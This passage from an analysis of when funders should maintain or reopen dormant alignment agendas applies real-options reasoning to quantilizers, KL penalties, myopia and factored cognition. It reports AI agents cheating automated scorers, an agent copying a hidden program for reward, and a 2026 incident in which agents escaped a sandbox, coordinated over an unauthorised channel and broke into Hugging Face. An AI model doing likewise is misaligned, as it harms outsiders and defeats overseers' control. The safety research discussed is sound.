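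*What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) raises a different problem: the value of an option depends on really being able to abandon the project. A research manager usually lacks the clear price and fixed expiry date that come with a financial option, and can't prove that a project has failed. A method that misses its target might still work with more time, more money or a different use. The people running the project also have careers tied to it and may not know what else the organisation could fund. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but kept reprieving.

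Suppose that, in the example, the team talks the funder into restarting even when the change doesn't come. This would happen in 70% of cases, with an expected loss of 4 each time, or 2.8 on average. The option would then be worth 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4. If maintenance costs 2, the funder has an expected net loss of 0.6 and would do better to let the agenda lapse.

Adner and Levinthal recommend setting a project's limits in advance, including its deadline, the methods it may use and the problem it may address. They admit that such limits can stop people from pursuing the useful things that failed projects often turn up unexpectedly. A strict rule might have kept Ought from moving on to Elicit, for example. I would be stricter about restarting a dormant agenda than about what people may explore within a small budget, because most of the money is at stake in the restart.

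### Whether waiting teaches anything

In the two-stage example, the funder learns by waiting to see whether other people's work on models and tools removes the constraint. Sometimes, though, the only way to learn is to do the work. Pindyck notes that a firm may then be right to invest early, even when the project looks unprofitable by ordinary accounting.

Suppose instead that today's 10% chance of success reflects a 25% chance that the method is sound, in which case full work would succeed 40% of the time, and a 75% chance that it is unsound and would always fail. Waiting two years won't reveal which is true. Starting the full work without a trial still has an expected value of −4. But if a trial costing 1 would settle the question, it is worth 0.25 × 14 − 1 = 2.5, and the funder should pay for it now.

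Waiting is informative if work stopped because the models were too weak, but probably not if a team left after one ambiguous experiment. The record of why work stopped helps to tell these cases apart.

### When someone else might do the work

Another group may return to the agenda first, which in commercial research is a threat. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2000) studies two firms competing for a patent that only one can win. Fear of losing can make a firm invest too early. But both firms may hold back for longer than a single firm would, because neither wants to set off a race.

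A funder who wants AI to be safe doesn't lose when another group succeeds, so they have little reason to fear coming second, though researchers who want credit still may. But the option is worth less to this funder because their money may not be needed. If there is a 50% chance that somebody else would do the same work once the constraint was gone, the 4.2 falls to 2.1.

If every funder makes this calculation, nobody may act. Pindyck changes the factory example so that two firms can build, and neither can learn whether a factory earns $1,500 or $500 a year until one of them builds. A firm that builds first has an expected profit of $1,000. If it waits while the other firm builds, its expected profit is $2,955. If both wait a year, learn nothing and then build, each has an expected profit of $909. Each firm would therefore like the other to go first, and the problem is worse with four or five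 firms.

Funders watching the same dormant agenda are in a similar position to the two firms in Pindyck's example, each of which can wait for the other to build first, and a deadline makes waiting more harmful. Funders can avoid this standoff by agreeing who will test the agenda and sharing the cost. In Pindyck's example, tossing a coin to decide who builds first would give each firm an expected profit of $1,977.50, about twice what it gets if both wait.

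### How much the guesses matter

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their starting values. The last column shows the most that maintenance could be worth over the two years.

| Change to the example | Option if maintained | Option after a lapse | Maintenance worth up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Chance that the constraint goes: 10% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
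| Chance that the constraint goes: 50% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Later chance of success: 25% | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Later chance of success: 60% | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Value of success: 40 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Value of success: 90 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Restart cost after a lapse: 12 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Restart cost after a lapse: 30 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Chance of being too late: 25% | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Chance of being too late: 50% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
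| Chance of being too late: 60% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The option's value is very uncertain, and errors in two inputs multiply. A pessimist who puts the chance of the change at 15% and the later chance of success at 25% gets a value of 0.75, while an optimist who puts them at 50% and 60% gets 13. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about an agenda that nobody has worked on for five years.

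They disagree less about maintenance. The pessimist would spend up to 0.75 on it and the optimist up to 4, because neither would spend more than the expected saving in restart effort. That saving is also easier to estimate than the value of success. The former team can estimate how long a competent newcomer would need to get the code running and repeat the last experiment, and how much longer it would take without the team's help.

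Maintenance would be worthwhile in every row except the last if its total cost were 0.5, but in only half of the rows if it were 2.

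## Setting triggers for new capabilities, new tools and cheaper compute

A note that reads "look at factored cognition again when models are better" doesn't help anyone decide when to act. Companies release better models every few months, so the condition is nearly always true. A usable trigger has four parts:

- a quantity that someone can measure
- a threshold for that quantity
- a named person who checks it, and a date for the check
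- a link to the binding constraint, so that crossing the threshold would remove the obstacle or a known part of it.

A trigger with a precise number, a date and a responsible person is still useless if it measures something that never held the agenda back. For example, "when the 2020 experiment on impact measures costs under $500 to rerun" would be a poor trigger for reopening that agenda. AI agents could probably rerun the experiment for a small sum now, but neither of the likely reasons for leaving the agenda had to do with the cost of experiments.

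A trigger is easier to set for factored cognition. One of its two recorded problems was that small steps were unreliable, and we can calculate how reliable they need to be. If a model judges each step of an argument correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step of a five-step argument right about 77% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 95%. For a fifty-step argument, 99% per step gives only about 61%, and reaching 95% takes about 99.9% per step.

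Suppose the team starts with five steps and asks for 99% accuracy. A model has to judge about 300 steps without a mistake before the team can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below 1%. The trigger could then be "a model judges 300 steps of this kind without a mistake", and a named person would run the test every April and October. Someone would first have to write 300 steps with agreed answers, because Ought's participants often disagreed about which steps were valid. Passing the test would not solve the agenda's other problem, that small steps can hide a deception.

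### Why general benchmark scores make poor triggers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. A general score on a famous benchmark may not track the ability that an agenda needs, although setting a threshold on one is convenient because somebody else does the measuring.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 4,605 benchmark scores from 782 models into one general capability score per model. For five benchmarks, Zhu used records of individual answers to check whether the general score ranked models in the same order as those answers did. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but for chess puzzles it was 0.10. If an alignment method depends on an unusual skill, such as judging one step of an argument without seeing the rest, a general score might be as poor a guide to that skill as it is to chess.

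Zhu's audit also found a problem with thresholds. Ten benchmarks anchor the capability scale, and six of them showed signs that models may have trained on the test questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the distances between them. One estimate of how fast prices fall at constant quality, which depends on those distances, dropped by more than half. It is therefore safer to claim that one model is more capable than another than to claim that capability has passed a set level, which is the kind of claim a trigger needs.

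Benchmarks also saturate, meaning the best models all score too close to the top for the test to separate them. One example is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. In a table of model scores by the research group Epoch AI, GPT-3.5 scores 64.8% on MMLU in November 2022, and within four months GPT-4 scores 86%. The highest score in the table over the next two years is 88%. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) lists MMLU as saturated, along with a school mathematics test and a programming test.

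If a test can stop being useful within a year, its threshold needs a review date within the next year. At the review, the person responsible should first check whether the test still distinguishes between the strongest models, and write a harder version if it doesn't.

Fixed dates can also be too slow, because progress comes in jumps when new models appear. In Zhu's price index, two months of 2025 account for half the total change over a year and a half. It makes sense to run the test after each major release and keep the calendar date as a backstop.

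The best task-specific test is usually the agenda's last experiment, rerun on a new model with the same task and scoring. The old result gives a baseline from when the work stopped. For AI safety via debate, the test might measure how many turns AI debaters can sustain. The team should keep some test items private so that future models can't train on them.

### Whether AI research agents make reopening cheaper

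A research agent is a language model that writes code, runs experiments and reads the results in a loop, with little human help. Two studies from the summer of 2026 give quite different impressions of what these agents can do, mainly because they used different kinds of task.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests).

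For each behaviour, four agents surveyed the literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate evaluator measured how far the model had moved from its original score towards a perfect one on three to five benchmarks, and took the geometric mean of these measurements. A method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. The agents could build on each other's results.

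For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team picked for further testing also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size.

The team also asked 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. On all seven behaviours the researchers tackled, the agents found a better method than the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison isn't direct, as the team points out, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

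An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 plus the cost of the graphics processors, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time.

Left to themselves, the agents followed the dominant literature. About 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% for power seeking, so they are unlikely to pick up an approach that few people write about. But the team also ran 30 trials in which an agent had to start by faithfully implementing a specific human idea, and these did about as well as the trials without that requirement. Someone can therefore give an agent a dormant method and ask for a fair implementation, as long as success can be scored.

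The score still needs checking, because Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents much less defined work. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data fed to a model has shifted. For each question, an agent running on Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 in model credits, GPUs and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

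They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the engineering was fine. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to step in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing.

The agents' research judgement was poor. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something else. Both agents finished with more than half their model credits unspent. The team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, though this agent used up its credits in just over two days.

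This study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will come soon, which they disclose. Still, the failures are specific enough to be a warning. A team that asks an agent to "find out whether this old idea works now" could easily get a confident negative answer from a weak experiment. A negative result from an agent-designed experiment should count for very little until a person has checked the design.

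Agents seem to reduce the work of reopening an agenda, but mostly the engineering work of getting old code to run and repeating the last experiment. This also weakens the case for paying to maintain an agenda while it is dormant.

For an agenda held back by engineering work, a trigger could be "an agent reproduces the main result of the last paper for under $1,000 without human help", which someone could try today. For an agenda that needs research judgement, it could be "in ten tests using the method of Kirgis and colleagues, the original authors give at least half of the agents' papers 4 out of 6 or better". Anyone can repeat that method with new unpublished papers. The first check should be soon, because both studies mainly used Opus 4.8 and newer models are already available.

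Some agendas have no score for an agent to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that a lot of important alignment research is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Even if no agent sabotages the work, convincing results could contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Research on HCH seems especially prone to such errors, because no existing benchmark settles whether HCH would withstand deliberate deception.

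### What machine-written proofs change

Some theoretical agendas stall because nobody can prove a result they depend on. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with arguments found by an early version of its model GPT-6 Astra. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of these problems for at least ten years. Each proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean users can mark a step as skipped, but Quartz (2026) reports no such marks in the ten proofs. OpenAI published another release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, in October.

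According to Willison (2026), OpenAI claims to have spent less than $2,000 on each problem, counting the price of the tokens. OpenAI's wording, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean roughly $2,000 for the whole set. Willison noted that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems the model failed to solve, so you can infer little from either figure about your chance of success.

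Formal checking may help dormant agendas more than active ones, because a dormant agenda may have no experts left to review proofs. In February, OpenAI released its model's attempts at ten research-level problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and warned that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. If a proof is written in Lean, a computer checks the steps, and a person can concentrate on reading the theorem statement.

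Someone still has to read the theorem statement, because Lean can't check whether it is the right one to prove. Suppose a model proves that, under certain assumptions, a CIRL assistant obeys every shutdown instruction as long as its list of possible goals includes the person's true goal. The proof could be correct and still not address CIRL's main problem, which arises when the true goal is missing from that list.

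A more useful theorem would establish how wrong the list can be before the assistant loses its reason to obey. To state it, someone has to choose a measure of error that fits the mistakes designers actually make. That choice depends on facts about people and engineering, so it can't be settled by proof. Agent foundations has a similar difficulty, because much of the work is finding a good definition of agency.

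The record should therefore separate "we have a precise conjecture and can't prove it" from "we don't know what to prove". Machine-written proofs do little to help with the second. For the first, the trigger has arguably been met already, and the simplest check is to give the conjecture to the strongest available model with a budget of perhaps $2,000. A disproof would be useful too, because it could show that the agenda needs a different assumption or can't work. A failed attempt would mean little, and the team could try again with the next model.

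Astra's mathematical ability may not carry over to alignment research. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists Astra's results in geometry, coding theory, group theory, quantum complexity, cryptography and combinatorics. Some alignment theory uses similar mathematics, but none of these results is about alignment.

### A worked example of cheaper computation

Suppose a team wants to test factored cognition on 50,000 questions. If it breaks each question into 100 small steps and each step uses 1,000 tokens, the experiment uses five billion tokens.

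Epoch AI's table gives the price of models that score at or above GPT-3.5's level on MMLU. For comparison, the last row below uses the GPT-6 Astra rates in *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), which are $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. The average is $20 per million tokens if the model reads three tokens for every one it writes.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | Five billion tokens |
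| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 | $100,000 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 | $10,000 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | $2,500 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 | $350 |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $20.00 | $100,000 |

If the team had stopped in late 2022 because of the cost, and had set its trigger at $10,000, the trigger would have fired in just over three months. By October 2024 the experiment cost less than a cheap laptop. (Stanford HAI repeats the first and fourth prices but puts the fall at "approximately 18 months". The dates are about 22 months apart.)

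This only helps if a model at GPT-3.5's level is good enough. Judging small, honest steps might need only a fixed level of ability, which keeps getting cheaper. But to test whether a system can hide a deception among those steps, the team needs the model best at deception that it can get. At Astra's rates, that experiment costs $100,000 again, though with a far better model.

Using prices from April 2024 to November 2025, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both can be true because the best models are bigger and write out much longer reasoning. If the price per token falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold.

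The average rate is also a poor guide to when a particular trigger will fire. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A tenfold fall takes about eight months at the faster rate and more than four years at the slower one.

Newer figures are less encouraging. Zhu estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%), but didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Gundlach's team tracked the models that offered the best performance for their price.

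Price per token can mislead, because a model with cheaper tokens may use more of them per task. An early version of Zhu's paper included a result on the price of a completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the revised version. The token counts all come from one measurement in the summer of 2026, and some of the resulting estimates show the price rising while others show it falling. Zhu also cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but Zhu's data include too few of the same models to test it.

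Because the evidence is so unsettled, a team should base its trigger on the cost of completing its own experiment rather than on a published price trend. It can estimate that cost by running 1% of the experiment and multiplying by 100. For the five-billion-token experiment, the trial run would cost about $3.50 on the cheapest model in the table and $1,000 on Astra.

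## Setting triggers for changed threats and changed training methods

An agenda can become worth reopening even if its method works no better than when people left it. In the two-stage example, the full work costs 10 and success is worth 60, so a 10% chance of success doesn't justify starting now. If a new danger raised the value of success to 150, the same 10% chance would give an expected net value of 0.1 × 150 − 10 = 5, and the funder should start without waiting for better models.

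The value of an agenda's success depends on its threat model, the specific account of how an AI system could cause the harm the agenda aims to prevent. New evidence can make that account more likely. Developers can also change how they train models and remove something that had been preventing the harm. They can easily miss this loss because they never planned the protection and so don't monitor it.

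### How a quantilizer limits harm

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilizers for cases where a system's stated goal omits something people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If such a system searches for the single best plan, it may well find one that exploits the omission.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted probability distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by their expected usefulness for the goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to their original probabilities.

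With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks only from the best 1% of actions and makes each of them 100 times more likely. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so expected harm can grow by at most a factor of 1/q. If people's ordinary plans cause a disaster once in a million times, this quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000, even if nobody can tell in advance which plans are disastrous.

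The guarantee is useful only if the harm is rare in the trusted distribution. If ordinary plans cause the harm once in 100 times, a hundredfold increase allows it every time. As *When to use quantilization* puts it, a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves.

Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. One likely reason is that the limit applies to each choice separately, so if each choice can become 100 times more likely, a particular sequence of three can become 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000 times more likely.

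### The closeness penalty

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones likelier. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was when this training began. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard form, in which training maximises the average of

reward − b × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference model)

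Here b is the weight of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and it is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the reference model would rarely produce.

Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), includes a theorem that this training tilts the reference model towards high reward. The best possible trained model gives output *y* the probability

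π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where π₀ is the reference probability, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and R, exp(r/b) is at most exp(R/b) and Z is at least 1. No output can therefore become more than exp(R/b) times likelier, which corresponds to the quantilizer's 1/q. For a limit of 100, R/b has to be about 4.6.

The limit is measured from the reference model, so resetting the reference loosens it. With a limit of 100 per stage, three stages that each start from the latest model allow a factor of 1,000,000 from the original reference, as three choices by a quantilizer would. If the rewards are the same in each stage, the result is equivalent to one stage with a third of the penalty weight.

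*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a weakness that remains even with a fixed reference. If a trusted person would never take some action, its probability is zero, and a limit of 100 times that probability is also zero. But the reference model only imitates people, and after a limited number of examples it can't rule the action out in an unfamiliar situation. If it assigns the action a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same limit allows 1 in 100.

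The team proved that, after something unprecedented happens, an agent can earn nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to an ideal imitator. More training data helps only extremely slowly. When they trained a real language model this way, the result was bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody yet has a practical way to build one. Quantilizers have the same weakness if their trusted distribution comes from an imitator.

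### Whether the field adopted quantilization by accident

The participant in the earlier discussion who saw the penalty as accidental quantilization said developers added it because outputs "turned to mush" without it. If so, developers could drop it without realising they had lost anything.

Some developers use the penalty to keep training stable. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without it, and that a weight of just 0.0001 fixed the problem. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made errors increase during training on tasks that rewarded the model only at the end.

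But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* justifies the penalty as a way to keep a model from exploiting errors in the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer. This is close to Taylor's worry about goals that omit something. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives both reasons. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system for peer review, also uses the penalty to prevent over-optimisation.

"By accident" is therefore only partly right. Many developers want to stop models from exploiting a flawed score, though these recent sources aren't evidence of what the people who introduced the penalty intended. Any guarantee against rare disasters would be accidental, and the weights in use suggest it is usually very weak. The table assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a fixed reference model and perfect training. Real systems often rescale rewards, so the limits are only rough, and actual changes in probability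 may be far smaller.

| Penalty weight | Used in | An output can become at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.22 | Chosen to match a quantilizer with q = 0.01 | about 100 times likelier |
| 0.1 | *ReviewGuard* | about 22,000 times likelier |
| 0.0001 | *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* | about 10^4343 times likelier |

A weight of 0.0001 can stabilise training, but it offers no useful protection against a rare disaster.

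### Whether developers still use the penalty

Some have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for models that reason at length, leaves it out because such models move far from their starting point anyway. Others have weakened it. The Chinese company DeepSeek kept the penalty in the training formula for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), but reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics.

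Resetting the reference is also common. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, after finding that the penalty came to dominate as training went on and left the model little room to improve. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes updating the reference as standard practice.

This evidence comes from published research and an openly released model, so it doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do. But it is enough to set off a trigger such as "a major developer reports training without a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model".

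*DAPO* rewards the model for answers that a rule can check, so there is no reward model to exploit. This was a further reason to think it could do without the penalty. But checkable tasks have loopholes too. In a technical report from August 2026, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden program during training. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the reward reinforced this behaviour.

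The trigger shows that the question matters again, but a tight penalty can still make a model solve far fewer problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests penalty weights of up to 0.3 on a very small language model and compares them with a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier. At 0.3, the limit in the formula is a factor of about 28. On one set of problems, the model with the penalty solved 82.5% within eight attempts, slightly more than the 79.7% solved with rehearsal. On another, it solved only 20.7%, compared with 81.6% with rehearsal. A team that returns to quantilizers should find out which kinds of task allow a limit this tight before claiming any safety benefit.

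### Myopia

Myopia here means rewarding a model only for its current reply, in the hope that it won't try to influence what happens afterwards. The same participant thought the field had adopted this, too, mostly by accident. Training often stops when the model replies to a user or finishes a coding task, because over longer periods it is hard to work out which action earned the reward. The participant acknowledged that developers might also have had safety in mind, and that the practice might already have changed.

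That technical obstacle is getting smaller. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) presents a method for assigning credit over long interactions. With a model of about four billion parameters, it raised the success rate on new tasks to 36%, from 24% with a more usual method. (The closeness penalty had no noticeable effect on training there.)

Myopia can also weaken while developers keep the same stopping point. A model rewarded only at the end of a three-day coding task has three days to acquire access, leave files for later and influence people. A trigger should therefore track how long a model acts before it gets its reward, and what it can affect in that time. For example, the trigger could be "a developer reports training a model on tasks in which it acts for more than a day with access to outside systems".

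### What the agent incidents of 2026 change

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some safeguards switched off. Agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident from inside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but took part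 anyway.

OpenAI found that impossible tasks were an important cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting results by unauthorised means, and this behaviour became more common during at least one training run.

The incident strengthens the case for impact measures, because the agents harmed outsiders their task didn't mention. In principle, attainable utility preservation would penalise a break-in, since new access changes how well an agent could achieve other goals. But the incident also strengthens Armstrong's objection that an agent could avoid the penalty by using a second agent. Hundreds of agents shared tools and findings, so each one's own impact might have looked small.

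Quantilizers look more relevant too. Suppose a trusted person would cheat on an impossible task once in 10,000 attempts. Honest attempts all fail, so a system that always chooses the action with the best expected score would cheat every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cheat only 1% of the time. This protection would be much weaker if an agent quantilized each of hundreds of steps separately.

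The evidence on myopia is mixed. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that helped the others, so rewarding a model for its own task may not make it care only about that task. There is less reason to revisit CIRL, because it mainly addresses a machine's uncertainty about what people want, and these agents already knew they were doing something they weren't allowed to do.

One incident isn't enough to estimate how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use. OpenAI calls it an outlier, and in its later tests, agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. The outside investigators had only six days on site, and OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators said it made no important redactions beyond those they noted.

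The choice of agenda also depends on what caused the misbehaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to examine whether specific training runs reinforced it. If impossible tasks and faulty scoring explain most of the misbehaviour, fixing the tasks and scoring may be a better use of money than reopening any dormant agenda.

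### When a changed threat makes an agenda less valuable

New evidence can also make a threat seem less likely. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay a researcher first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, revisits three threat models the researcher had assigned probabilities to in early 2024. One was that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, could by itself create a misaligned system. The researcher had put the chance of this being a catastrophic problem at 5–10%, but lowered it to 1–5% because larger models had continued to behave like predictors.

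By the midpoints, that is a fall from 7.5% to 3%. In the two-stage example, success would then be worth 24 instead of 60 for an agenda that addresses only this danger. Even if the binding constraint disappeared, the work's expected net value would be 0.4 × 24 − 10 = −0.4, so the option to return would be worth nothing.

The same evidence could help microscope AI, which is safer if prediction alone doesn't produce a system with goals of its own.

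The researcher remained most worried about training on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. In early 2024, the estimated chance of catastrophe from such training was 20–25%. The essay argues that developers had done little of it but were moving towards it, which is a reason to keep watching myopia.

### Writing the threat model before choosing the agenda

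Supporters of almost any agenda can find support for it in a complicated incident. Someone who has always liked impact measures will notice the harm to outsiders, while someone who prefers CIRL will notice that the agents didn't ask for help with impossible tasks. Either may sincerely believe the incident led them to the agenda they already wanted to fund.

A simple check is to write the threat model first, without mentioning any agenda. It should describe the system, the situation and the steps that lead to harm, give a dated probability, and state what evidence would lower that probability. For the July incident, it might read: "An agent with tools gets a task it can't complete by permitted means. It takes a route it knows is forbidden and harms someone outside the company."

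A second person, ideally with no favourite among the agendas, then lists everything that could interrupt those steps, including ordinary engineering. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If that is right, the funder should set the value of success for an impact measure by counting only the harm that monitoring, better isolation and fewer impossible tasks would not prevent.

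## Keeping a small effort alive

When a trigger fires, someone still has to be able to restart the work, which gets harder the more of it has lapsed.

### How quickly an agenda lapses

People can leave within weeks when funding lapses. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) followed staff at American biomedical laboratories whose main government grant expired before its renewal came through. Every laboratory eventually got the renewal, but in laboratories with only one such grant, a wait of more than 30 days made staff 3 percentage points (about 40%) more likely to drop out of US employment. The effect lasted at least five years. For graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the increase was about 6 points.

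Most people stayed, so a short funding gap won't empty a laboratory of twenty, but an alignment team of three may not survive one departure. Tham and colleagues found no effect from a gap in laboratories with several grants, so a small group has good reason to look for a second funder.

Unwritten know-how is harder to measure. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can store in documents and files, from tacit knowledge, which they can't effectively pass on that way. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons, and that if design stopped and the existing designers had nobody to teach, anyone who started again later would partly have to reinvent the weapons.

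Factories seem to lose less know-how than economists once thought. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) went back to the original records of American wartime shipbuilding and found much less forgetting than earlier estimates, and possibly none. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes a similar result for aircraft, where production costs rose slightly around labour strikes and soon returned to their usual level. But supervisors and managers kept working through the strikes, so the companies always had people who knew how to build the planes, whereas a dormant agenda often loses everyone who worked on it. The aircraft study suggests that keeping even one experienced person could prevent much of the loss, although research is less repetitive than assembling planes.

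Research code often fails even when it is recent. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, tried to run the code behind 100 papers published at a leading conference between 2015 and 2024, spending about 6.5 hours per paper. The code ran fully for only 40 papers, and reproduced the original results for only 14 of those. All 100 papers had code that was still online, and 61 were from the last three years of the period, so age probably isn't the main explanation. Much of the code was probably incomplete from the start.

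Age has more effect on whether the code can be found at all. Only 36% of the links in the 2015 papers still worked, compared with more than 90% of those in papers from 2019 onwards.

Machine learning code has similar problems. In *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026), researchers could evaluate only 13 of 39 archived cases at first, and 24 after limited repairs. *Position* (2026) reports that the share of papers with public code fell in 2025 at all five major machine learning and computer vision conferences it covers, so future agendas may leave even less code behind.

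In *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013) estimated how quickly datasets are lost. They asked for the data behind 516 biology papers that were 2 to 22 years old. Among authors who said what had happened to their data, the odds that it still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age. At that rate, a dataset with a 90% chance of existing now would have about a 78% chance in five years and a 58% chance in ten. Some authors had data on floppy disks they could no longer read, so the rate may be lower for files in online storage.

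It can be worth writing to former researchers even after many years. In the same survey, about half the authors with a working email address replied, whether their papers were old or new.

Nobody seems to have measured how quickly newcomers stop joining an agenda as it goes dormant. Students mostly learn methods that somebody is available to teach, so they could stop joining as soon as the last supervisor changes subject.

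### Six ways to maintain an agenda

The table uses a rate of $150 an hour for a researcher's time, which is what Chen and colleagues paid. The hours for keeping code running assume one repair every quarter, each taking the average time reported by Muttakin and colleagues. The other time estimates and the cost of a student project are rough guesses.

| Form | What it preserves | Rough cost | When it is enough |
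| --- | --- | --- | --- |
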